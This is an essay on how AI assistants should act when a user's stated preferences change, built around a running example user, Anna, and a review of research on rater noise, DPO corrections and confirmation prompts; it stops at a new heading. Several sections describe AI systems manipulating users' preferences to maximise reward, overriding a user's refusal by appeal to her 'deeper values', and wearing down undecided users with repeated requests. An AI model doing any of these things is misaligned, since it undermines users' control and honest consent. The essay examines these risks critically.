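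If slips alone caused those reversals, people would be slipping about one time in five. More likely, people only slightly preferred one option in many of the pairs. The researchers therefore tested their models only on strong preferences. That makes sense for a clean test, but a good score on clear cases is weak evidence of how the models would do on close ones, where an assistant would most need help.

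Raters are somewhat steadier when the question is less about taste. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and their two ratings never differed by more than a point. But changes that small could easily reverse the order of two responses that someone had rated 3 and 4.

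Raters may not notice when the record of their choice is wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a version of the choice-blindness experiment in which 50 people compared AI responses and the researchers secretly swapped some of their choices. People missed 91% of the 200 swaps, about the same rate as in the original experiment with photographs. Some who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so a missed swap doesn't prove that the person had no preference.

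*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters' errors don't cancel out, so they can affect even a model of the average rater. In two datasets used for this kind of training, raters' inconsistency was biased in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

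One-sided errors can produce the wrong majority. Suppose 60% of raters would consider a response harmful if they noticed the problem in it, but a quarter of them miss it, while the other raters make no mistakes. Only 45% will call the response harmful, and collecting more ratings will not correct the result. Still, removing inconsistent raters removes their opinions along with their errors. If people who find a question difficult also tend to hold different views on it, the filtered data will be more consistent but less representative.

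### What people leave out of their instructions

Anna could avoid some of these problems by telling her assistant in her own words what she wants. But people aren't very good at describing their own preferences. At the end of the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues asked people how much each feature had influenced them. The most consistent people's answers were the furthest from the weights their choices implied, apparently because they named more features than they had used. (The groups differed on only one of three measures, and only just.)

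*Should I State or Should I Show?*, first released in March 2026, gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent books a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it. If she adds "no long layovers" next time, a developer who compares the two instructions may think she has changed her mind, although she has only stated a preference she left out the first time.

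In the experiment, 267 Americans made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. They could look back at their choices as they wrote, and had a financial reason to write clearly. Afterwards they made 13 similar choices themselves, so that the researchers could see how often different agents would have chosen the same:

| What the agent knew about the person | Choices it matched |
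|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| The 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A description that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

Just two earlier choices, if selected well, worked as well as the instructions. The AI-written descriptions show that the information can be put into words, and that people left some of it out. People's descriptions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's.

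The advantage of choices is modest. The choices worked better for 46% of people and the instructions for 28%. Neither was clearly better among people whose choices followed the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The advantage of choices grew with the number of departures from that theory, such as preferring a sure sum to a gamble but switching when the chances of winning either one shrink by the same factor. Such preferences are probably harder to put into words.

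We also can't tell how close 74% is to the best possible result, because people never faced exactly the same set of choices twice. Five of the first 13 came from Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, where many people deliberately varied their answers. The agents matched only 69% of the hard choices even when they knew the earlier ones, and it may not be possible to do much better.

Lotteries suit this method because everything that matters to the choice is on the screen. Anna's past bookings would show her dislike of layovers only if she had turned down cheaper flights with layovers. When a question has never come up, such as whether the assistant may tell an airline about her medical condition, a written instruction may be the only evidence of what she wants.

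People were poor judges of which method worked for them. When they had to choose between the two agents and one was better, 56% picked it, which is not statistically different from chance. Those who chose the agent with their instructions wrongly believed, on average, that it was more accurate.

The researchers also gave agents both the instructions and the past choices, and looked at cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time, and one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Anna's choice of product could therefore determine whether her instructions or her past choices count for more, probably without her knowing that the two conflict.

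## Which preference should an AI follow when a person's answers change?

Suppose that in January Anna lets her assistant handle messages from her family, in June she withdraws the permission, and in December she gives it again. Even if none of these answers was a mistake, it is unclear which should guide the assistant. Collecting more answers won't settle this, because the question is what an assistant owes her.

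A good rule for the assistant's decisions can be a bad one for its developer's. The assistant has to decide today whether to reply to Anna's sister. The developer has to decide what to train the assistant for, which means deciding what would count as having served Anna well over the whole year.

### The latest answer

The obvious rule is to follow Anna's most recent answer. She has to live with the replies, and her December answer draws on the most experience. Her permission also determines what the assistant may do, besides being evidence of what she wants. If she asks a house-sitter for her keys back, he has to return them even if he is rightly sure that she will regret it. Likewise, the assistant should have stopped in June whether or not she was going to change her mind again.

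Following a person's latest answer becomes a problem when a developer makes the AI maximise it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why. It starts from the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an AI acts, the world changes, and a reward function scores each step. The AI learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the total score. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects how she judges the AI, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same reply to Anna's sister might score +5 by her January standards and −5 by her June ones.

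If her standards at each moment score that moment's step, the AI maximises

R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

where θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂ are her successive cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and they illustrate it with Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates the idea at first, so the first dose scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores every further dose at +100. Over three steps the AI earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so if it plans at least that far ahead, it will convert him.

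An assistant trained this way would have had a reason to change Anna's mind in June, since a few weeks of annoyance would lead to months of approval. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks already optimise for something close to this objective.

An AI that doesn't plan ahead has less incentive to change people's preferences, because many ways of doing so take time and are rewarded only later. But clickbait works in a single step, and only a system that looks further ahead would account for the resulting loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is safe in general.

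Obeying Anna's latest instruction is different from maximising her future approval. An assistant that stops and restarts when she tells it to doesn't need to plan for what she will say next. So her latest answer seems right for deciding whether the assistant may act, but it's a poor measure of how well the assistant has served her.

### The earlier answer

People sometimes want an AI to follow their earlier preference over a later one. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If Anna had said in January, "don't let me switch this off just because I'm cross with my sister", there would be some case for resisting her in June.

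Economists have a similar dispute about people who choose one thing in advance and another when the moment comes. Some trust the advance choice, because temptation hasn't yet distorted it. Others trust the later one, because people only properly appreciate a reward when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe both views in *Beyond Revealed Preference* and think the pattern of choices can't show which is right.

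Developers also have a technical reason to prefer the earlier answer. If January's reward function scores the AI's actions all year, changing Anna's mind in June can't affect the scores, so the AI seems to have no incentive to try.

An AI that always follows the preferences a person first stated can lock in mistaken beliefs. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences. The AI will keep him one, and if he recovers, it will convert him back. Asking him again every few months may not help, because he will just restate the views the AI has locked in.

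Scoring an AI by a person's original preferences can even reward it for changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI can motivate him to become one, but he will then dislike the life. By his original preferences, the AI should still push him to become a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

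People who favor following the earlier answer can limit that rule to cases like Alice's, where the person asked in advance to be held to it. Anna never asked for that, so her January answer has no special authority in June. Even Alice may need a way to cancel her request, since her doctor might have given her the all-clear.

### An average over time

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a person's past, present and future selves like members of a group. He argues that when her values change over time, she should pick the option with the highest weighted average of the values her selves give it. This approach is attractive because it takes every self into account.

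Suppose letting the assistant handle family messages is worth +6 to Anna in January, −10 in June and +5 in December. With equal weights, the average is about +0.3, so the assistant should carry on. If June counts double, perhaps because that was when she thought hardest about it, the average is −2.25 and the assistant should stop. We can't tell from her three answers which weights to use.

We can't get the numbers from them either. If Anna is only expressing herself more strongly in June, so that her −10 means what −5 would have meant in January, the equal-weight average rises to +2. Preference learning can't provide a common scale, because its scores reflect how consistently she chooses, not how much she cares.

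*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises a deeper objection, drawn from Christine Korsgaard and other philosophers. A person has one life to run and isn't just a collection of moments, so in December Anna probably doesn't see her June self as a separate person with a vote. She may think that she was wrong in June, or that she was right then but her reasons no longer apply. Averaging treats a view she has rejected like one she still holds. Pettigrew's approach can handle this by giving rejected views less weight, but then her December judgement largely determines the result, which is nearly the same as following her latest answer.

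Averaging makes more sense when the assistant is about to do something permanent. Anna has already changed her mind twice, so she may well do so again. If the assistant proposes to tell her whole family that it now answers for her, the effects will still be there next June, and following only her December answer would ignore what she may want by then.

### Acting only where the answers agree

Bernheim and Rangel don't use weights. They call one option unambiguously chosen over another if, roughly, the person never picks the second when the first is available. They don't ask what she truly prefers. In their view, choices deserve respect because they are choices, and when choices conflict, an economist should accept that they give no clear guidance.

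Anna's choices don't show whether the assistant should handle her family messages, because she has chosen both ways. But suppose that each time she could also have let it share the messages with advertisers for a discount, and she never did when she could keep them private. Then her preference for privacy over the discount is settled, even though her other answers keep changing.

Which preference an AI should follow depends largely on whether the person's answers really conflict. Bernheim and Rangel distinguish the options themselves from "ancillary conditions", such as the time of the choice, the default or the way a screen presents the options. They suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else chose for the person. If it would, as with the color of a car, it belongs to the option. Suppose Anna gives different answers in January and June about letting an assistant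 handle her messages. If her mother was ill in June, the assistant would have been handling different messages, so her answers don't conflict. If the app had only reworded the question, they do. An analyst could then discard her answer to the wording that confused her, if there were good grounds for thinking that it had.

Slips are a serious problem for this approach. Suppose Anna always wants her messages kept private but clicks the wrong button one time in ten. If she is asked 20 times, the chance that she never clicks the wrong one is only 12% (0.9²⁰). A longer record is more likely to contain a slip, so less can be concluded from it unless someone removes the slips, which requires knowing which answers were slips.

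Carroll and colleagues propose a similar unanimity rule for AI. A policy passes if, by the standards of every cognitive state the person could come to have, it should do at least as well as an AI that does nothing:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

Here EU is the expected total reward. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved by one set of standards without getting worse by another. This rule is called ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". Doing nothing always passes, and in a case like Anna's it may be the only policy that does, since by her June standards any reply to her sister is worse than none.

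ParetoUD is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare:

| Objective | Whose standards score each step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Anna's at that moment | Changing her pays if later approval outweighs early objections |
| Final reward | Anna's at the end | Her early objections count for nothing, so manipulation pays even sooner |
| Initial reward | Anna's at the start | The AI locks her in, or pushes her into a life she comes to dislike |
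| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her outgrow them, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Anna's at that moment, but the AI mustn't alter how they develop | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Myopic reward | Anna's now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
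| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

Final reward is the objective most relevant to chatbots. Carroll and colleagues think standard training from human feedback resembles it, because people rate a response after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have influenced them.

Carroll and colleagues' examples are deliberately tiny. They prove that each objective fails somewhere, but not that it fails in a typical product. The two most cautious objectives also need a clear definition of "doing nothing", which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard to give. Even silence isn't neutral in Anna's case. By June, her family is used to quick replies, so if the assistant stops replying, her sister may think that Anna is angry with her.

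### What she would want on reflection

Perhaps the assistant should follow what Anna would want if she knew the facts and had thought them through. Suppose she withdrew permission in June because she wrongly believed her employer could read the messages. She would give it again once someone corrected her, so her refusal was a poor guide to what she wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It works well when only her beliefs have changed.

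It works less well when there is no error to correct. Behavioural economists often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned properly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this assumes each of us has a rational agent inside a psychological shell. On that assumption, Anna would have consistent preferences if we removed the effects of her mood, the wording of the question and the last thing her sister said to her. But she may have no settled view about family messages to recover. The experiments on constructed preferences also suggest this, at least for unfamiliar questions.

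*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* argues that if people's choices vary with context, an economist needs some further principle to infer their welfare from those choices. She can assume that what is good for a person doesn't vary with context, or she can let the person's own choices decide. The first option may overrule Anna, and the second leaves the contradictions in her choices unresolved. Thoma (2020), discussing Sugden's work, describes the same difficulty in staying anti-paternalist when people's choices don't reflect one consistent preference.

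*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a reply that doesn't assume a perfect reasoner inside Anna. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, we only ask which preferences would be coherent with the rest of what Anna thinks. Suppose she wants her sister to feel supported, believes that this means writing to her personally, and also wants the assistant to do the writing. She could resolve this conflict by going back to writing the messages herself or by deciding that phone calls matter more, and coherence alone doesn't favour either.

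The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a child, change what a person cares about in ways she can't appreciate beforehand, however much information she has. Suppose Anna had a baby in the autumn, and in December she happily hands the family messages over to her assistant. The experience created her new preference, so it isn't a better-informed version of the one she had in June. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become, which is a question Anna's assistant can't answer for her.

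There is also a practical danger in acting on an estimate of what a more thoughtful Anna would say, because the assistant can dismiss any protest from the real Anna as a lack of thought. The assistant can more safely use the estimate as a reason to tell her something ("your employer can't see these messages") than as a reason to overrule her.

### Norms for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think all these proposals aim at the wrong thing. In their view, people's preferences come from their values and reasons, so preferences aren't basic enough to be the final target, and when they change there may be no fact about which of them should count. They would instead align an AI with the standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on.

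They argue that developers already do something like this. When raters compare two chatbot responses, they usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they want for themselves, so their choices are data about a standard.

For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the ideal of a good assistant as the target. Such an assistant doesn't pretend to be sure what a person wants or assume that a preference in one situation applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best. It lets the person's values change without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, which matters here because Anna's sister, who receives the machine's messages, has no say of her own under any of the other targets.

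By these norms, the assistant would stop in June and start again in December, and it wouldn't lobby her in between.

But norms can be vague just where Anna needs them to be clear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. An assistant could use that to ignore Anna's June refusal, on the grounds that she values staying in touch with her family. Norms also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that values shift through cultural drift, new generations and sudden changes in circumstances, so the problem of changing preferences reappears at the level of society.

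Still, changing norms are less of a problem than changing preferences. People usually argue about norms in public, whereas an assistant could influence Anna's preferences without anyone else noticing. Norms can also establish who decides without establishing what is best, as they do for doctors and lawyers. And people generally manage to help friends who change their minds without having a theory of how to do it, which is why Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about AI.

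Preferences still matter under role norms, because the assistant has to learn what Anna wants. The norms determine how it may act on each kind of answer. For example, a withdrawal of permission could take effect immediately, but a guess about her deeper values could only justify asking her a question.

### Which changes should count

A norm such as "let her values change, but don't manipulate them" requires some way to tell good changes from bad ones. Keswani and colleagues call changes that come from reflection legitimate and those that come from tiredness arbitrary, but it is hard to tell which kind their own results show. The people who came to rely more and more on one feature of the kidney patients may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier choices the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor their later ones.

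The technical remedy also depends on why the person's answers changed. A developer can give recent choices more weight if the change is legitimate, use methods that tolerate noise if it is arbitrary, or keep asking if the person is still forming a view. To find out which remedy fits, Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. That should help, though people in the choice-blindness experiments gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made.

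A change can also be sincere and lasting but still illegitimate. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If the assistant got Anna to say yes again in December by showing her an honest record of the family birthdays she had forgotten since June, that would be persuasion. Hiding her sister's messages to make her feel overwhelmed would be manipulation, but her "yes" would look the same in the data. Much of product design falls between the two. For example, an assistant that asks in a warm voice late in the evening, when she is tired, neither gives her a reason nor deceives her.

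Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on Carroll and colleagues' work but object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They think AI systems can't avoid influencing people and that influence isn't bad in itself, so developers should govern how it happens. They propose limits on what an AI may do while trying to improve someone's wellbeing. One limit, inner coherence, restricts how much lasting conflict the AI may cause between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another, reflective endorsement, requires that the person doesn't look back at the end and wish things had gone some other way that was readily available.

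The second limit has the same flaw as final reward. Anna judges the year by her final standards, so an assistant that spent the autumn making her content with its help would pass. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and keep people's changing values grounded in accurate beliefs, and those requirements would have to rule out such an assistant. Their proposal is an untested mathematical sketch, and someone would still have to decide how much conflict or regret is acceptable.

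### Can an AI create the stability it measures?

The assistant could cause Anna to stop changing her answer after December without changing her mind. Her developer might then mistakenly conclude that she has made up her mind.

Suppose a user is torn about giving an app permission, and has a 40% chance of saying yes each time it asks. The app asks again each time she says no, and stops asking once she says yes. There is a 78% chance that it has her permission after three requests (1 − 0.6³), and a 92% chance after five. Her record shows unbroken consent from then on, although she would still say no 60% of the time if asked again.

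The assistant could also try to persuade her. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than world championship debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. People may also resist an AI less. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants talked with an AI about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their views more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine.

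Those were open attempts to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden persuasion by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

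That is good evidence against the fear that an assistant could steadily shift Anna's views without her noticing, but the topic was economic policy, not delegation. Velez and colleagues find the result reassuring partly because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. An assistant has less need to force one, because it can ask "shall I answer your sister?" on any day and make its case in the same message. But Anna knows her family far better than most people know an economic policy, so she may be harder to persuade. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on what people permit an AI to do.

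Persuasion may also weaken views more easily than it strengthens them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried to strengthen some people's political views and weaken others'. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, and there was no sign that they strengthened anyone's views. If permissions work the same way, an assistant could talk Anna out of her June refusal more easily than it could make her December permission last.

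Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference from how the person's standards would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Nobody can observe that difference for Anna alone, but a developer could estimate it for a group by randomly choosing which people's assistants may bring up permissions. An independent researcher would then ask everyone the same questions. If the people whose assistants could bring up permissions settled on "yes" while the others kept changing their answers, the assistants would have created the stability.

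## How can an AI system act well on unstable answers?

Whichever preference an assistant should follow, its developer has to work with answers that people may not repeat. The cause of the instability matters, because a remedy that suits one cause can make the problem worse when the cause is different. Anna's older answers help to correct the mistake if she clicked the wrong button in June, but they make her current preference harder to identify if she changed her mind.

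### Collecting better answers

Developers can repeat some questions to estimate how often people slip. After a pilot study, Keswani and colleagues chose six pairs of kidney patients to repeat, some easy and some hard. The repeats took up 12 of the 60 questions in a session. In the easiest pairs, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, while in the hardest, four favoured each. A developer who repeated only easy questions, such as whether an assistant may tell a dentist when Anna is free, would wrongly conclude that people hardly ever slip.

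Repeated questions measure a group's consistency better than one person's. Someone who mistakenly picks the option they like less 20% of the time will still match on all six repeated pairs in about one session in ten (0.68⁶), and will look perfectly consistent.

Asking someone several questions about the same permission and taking the majority answer reduces the effect of slips. If Anna slips one time in ten, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 0.9% of the time. This works only if her slips are unrelated. If she misunderstands the term "calendar access", she will misunderstand it in every question. And if three questions make her think of three different recipients, the majority answer hides real differences in what she would allow for each.

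Certainty ratings help identify close calls, since people who feel sure tend to repeat their answers. Response times might also identify them without an extra question, because Keswani and colleagues found that answers were less stable when people took longer. In a settings menu, though, a slow answer may only mean that the person was interrupted. Asking for reasons is most useful when answers depend on context. If Anna writes "fine, it's only delivery firms", the developer knows which situation she had in mind.

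When an AI system asks a user a question, it should also explain what the task requires. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 Americans which data an imaginary assistant needed for various tasks and whether it could share them. When the assistant requested data it didn't need, people agreed 78% of the time if they thought it needed the data and 38% of the time if they realised it didn't. Some answers that look like privacy preferences are therefore partly guesses about how software works.

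### Correcting for slips

If a developer knows how often people slip, training can allow for it. An early method, from 2024, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO). In ordinary DPO, each recorded choice of A over B adds a penalty, L(A over B), which is larger the less the model favours A. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replaced it with

[(1 − e) × L(A over B) − e × L(B over A)] / (1 − 2e)

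where e is the chance that the record is the wrong way round. With e = 0.2, the two weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Suppose Anna really prefers A. In the 80% of cases where the record is right, training adds 1.33 × L(A over B) and subtracts 0.33 × L(B over A). In the other 20% it does the reverse. On average the L(B over A) terms cancel, and exactly one L(A over B) remains, as if nobody had ever slipped.

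This correction would fix the bank statements example, where slips on a confusing question reduced Anna's refusals from 95% to 77%. The corrected share is (0.77 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 95%. But the correction uses the same slip rate for every question. Anna made no slips about her calendar, which she refused to share 80% of the time. The correction would raise that share to (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 100%, which would mean that she never wants to share it.

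In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate slip rate for each comparison, using features such as the length of the two responses. They tested this by reversing some of the choices in existing datasets and training a small language model on the altered data. With 40% of choices reversed in one dataset, the model trained with their method picked the better of two new responses 71% of the time, compared with 52% for ordinary DPO and 48% for Chowdhury and colleagues' version. With none reversed, the figures were 73%, 68% and 70%.

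The test suited the method, however, because Xu and colleagues used a rule based partly on length to choose which answers to reverse, and their method looked for patterns in length. People who hit the wrong button at random leave no such pattern.

Answers from people who are torn need a different correction, because neither choice is a mistake. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) estimate whether each recorded choice is right, reversed or close to a tie, and train the model not to favour either option strongly when it looks like a tie. With 30% of choices reversed, their model's responses beat those of ordinary DPO trained on clean data in 62% of comparisons on one set of 80 questions. The next-best method won 57%, a difference of only about four questions. Averaged over a much wider set of 57 tests, their method won 60.5% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, and the runner-up won 55.5%.

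It was much worse at recognising real ambivalence. It gave "tie" an average weight of 0.08 for pairs on which human raters were unanimous and 0.10 for pairs that most raters called a tie.

The method is also somewhat circular, because it uses the partly trained model's own predictions to decide whether a recorded choice is wrong. Cho and colleagues include safeguards against this, and the reversal score ranked an artificially reversed choice above an untouched one about 73% of the time. But suppose nearly everyone lets an assistant give airlines their phone number and Anna firmly refuses. A model trained mostly on other people's choices could treat her refusal as a mistake and learn the opposite. This is a bad risk for a personal assistant, though it may be acceptable for a general chatbot.

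### Discounting old answers

If people have really changed their minds, developers can give recent answers more weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply each answer's penalty by

γ^age

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 and the newest answers have age 0. Take the version of Anna who approved of delegating a task 90% of the time in the first half of the year and 30% in the second. Equal weights gave a misleading 60%. If γ is 0.8 per month, the older half gets only 21% of the weight, and the fitted approval rate falls to 42%. With γ at 0.5 it falls to 31%, almost exactly her current view.

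Discounting older answers discards information. With γ at 0.5, a year of answers is about as informative as three months of equally weighted ones. If Anna never changed her mind and only occasionally answers wrongly by mistake, discounting only makes the estimate worse.

Son and colleagues tested their method on simulated changes, for example by labelling older comparisons with one scoring model and newer ones with another. When most preferences had reversed recently, it beat ordinary DPO by up to 20 percentage points, and it did no worse when nothing had changed. But in some tests they set γ using the date of the change, which no developer would know. The simulated changes were also permanent, whereas Kiley and Vaisey found that most changes in survey answers don't last. If Anna refuses to share her calendar for a month after a data leak, heavily discounting her older answers will make the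 assistant give that month too much weight.

Newer work suggests checking for drift before correcting for it. *SPRInG* (2026) splits real users' writing into five periods and finds that the first and last differ by more than the random variation within the same person's history. It doesn't assume that this whole difference is a change of preference, since people may have written about other subjects. In *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), removing the weighting for recency and order clearly hurt performance on a tagging task but made less difference on another.

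Discarding old messages works badly. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), AI models read six months of simulated conversations in which a life event changes what a user wants. One user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct advice but never says so. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 52% of questions about such changes correctly with the full history and 43% with only the ten most recent messages. The recent messages often left out the event that explained the change.

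The remedy that worked was adding one sentence that stated the change outright. This raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 percentage points and a Gemini 4 model's by 11, even though both had already seen all the relevant conversations. An assistant that learns of Anna's new job might therefore do better to ask her what has changed than to guess.

An AI system that asks whether an event has changed someone's preferences should expect to hear that little has changed. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six related preferences before and after an event they had planned. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of those changes were probably errors in answering, so the true share may be lower.

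The date of an answer also matters less if Anna is still learning what she likes. Suppose an assistant's bookings are worth +1 to her on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and she says yes whenever her average experience so far is positive. Her chance of saying yes is 60% after one booking, 84% after 16 and 98% after 64, even though her tastes stay the same. For someone like Anna, a developer could weight each answer by how much she had used the feature when she gave it, which none of these training methods does. This weighting wouldn't help if a bad first booking made her stop using the feature permanently.

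### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything, such as the recipient of a message, that affects people's answers but is missing from the data. To deal with it, their method predicts a range of scores for each option instead of one. In one version, each option's score has an average μ and a spread σ, and the chance of choosing A over B is

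Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal curve.

Suppose an automatic reply is worth +4 to Anna when it goes to a delivery firm and −3 when it goes to her sister, and the two are equally common. The average is +0.5, so an assistant that used only the average would always reply. The standard deviation is 3.5, which suggests that the reply is sometimes a serious mistake. A cautious assistant could subtract the standard deviation from the average and, because the result (−3) is negative, check with Anna before replying.

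Siththaranjan and colleagues tried something similar on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They penalised responses with a wide range of scores, which greatly reduced how often the model preferred responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

But a developer who sees a wide range still has to find out what is missing. The range may also reflect differences between people. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that these models do not record which answers came from the same person. If half of all users always want automatic replies and the other half never do, the model predicts a wide range for everybody, even though each user's answer is stable.

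### When to ask again

An assistant can also ask again before it acts instead of relying on a stored answer. This is especially useful when the answer depends on context, because a question such as "Shall I send this to your sister?" supplies details that the original survey left out. Asking again also catches slips and changes of mind. It helps less when someone is torn, because their new answer may be no more settled than the old one.

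Suppose q is the chance that the stored answer is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and C is the cost of interrupting Anna. Acting without asking loses q × L on average. Asking costs C, assuming that her new answer is right. So asking pays when

q × L > C

If a stored answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and the burden of asking is 1, a possible loss of 5 gives an expected loss of 0.5, which doesn't justify a question. A possible loss of 500 gives an expected loss of 50, which does. The same stored answer can therefore be good enough for archiving a newsletter but not nearly good enough for telling Anna's employer about a medical appointment.

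Her new answer may be a slip too. If she slips one time in ten and the assistant acts only when she says yes again, the chance of an unwanted action falls from 10% to 1%, and the expected loss falls from 50 to 5. But she will sometimes block something she wanted by mistake.

The chance that a stored answer is wrong grows with age, but perhaps more slowly than one might think. In the earlier example, people slipped one time in ten, and about six in a hundred changed their minds between January and June. If asking costs 1, those figures imply the following:

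| Age of the answer | Chance that it is wrong | Ask if a mistake would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 10% | 10 |
| Five months | 15% | 7 |
| Eleven months | 19% | 5 |

More than half of the risk after eleven months was already present on the first day, so a developer may gain more by confirming an important permission when Anna first gives it than by checking it every year.

Permissions that expire still make sense where people do change their minds, and the rule can help set how long they last. If a mistake would mean a loss of 6, the permission should lapse some time between June and December. If the loss would be 500, the assistant should ask every time. Permissions the assistant uses often should lapse sooner, because one renewal covers many actions. If Anna's assistant will use a permission 20 times before the next renewal, and each mistake means a loss of only 1, a 15%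 chance of error still means an expected loss of 3.

The assistant should ask about refusals on the same schedule as permissions, so that it doesn't wear down people who are undecided.

### Actions that people can undo

Reversibility reduces L, but only if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose a mistake causes a loss of 500 if it stands and 5 if Anna reverses it. Suppose also that the chance of a mistake is 10% and that asking her counts as a loss of 1. If she always notices mistakes, acting without asking has an expected loss of 0.5, so the assistant needn't ask. If she notices 95% of them, the average loss per mistake is about 30 (0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 500). The expected loss is then about 3, so the assistant should ask, even though the action can be undone.

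In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an AI agent for five everyday tasks and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for writing and sending an email to a professor and 2.40 for checking which version of an assignment to submit, although the researchers considered the assignment task higher-stakes. The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 named the missing confirmation as a risk. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

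That student's instruction and later complaint may be consistent. The student may have agreed to send a suitable email without agreeing to that particular one, which they couldn't judge before it was written. The email also differed from the assignment check in three ways: it couldn't be taken back, it reached another person, and the agent performed the final step itself. Pochampally and colleagues can't tell which of these mattered most, but a preview would address all three, and 15 of the 20 students asked for better previews.

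### The cost of too many questions

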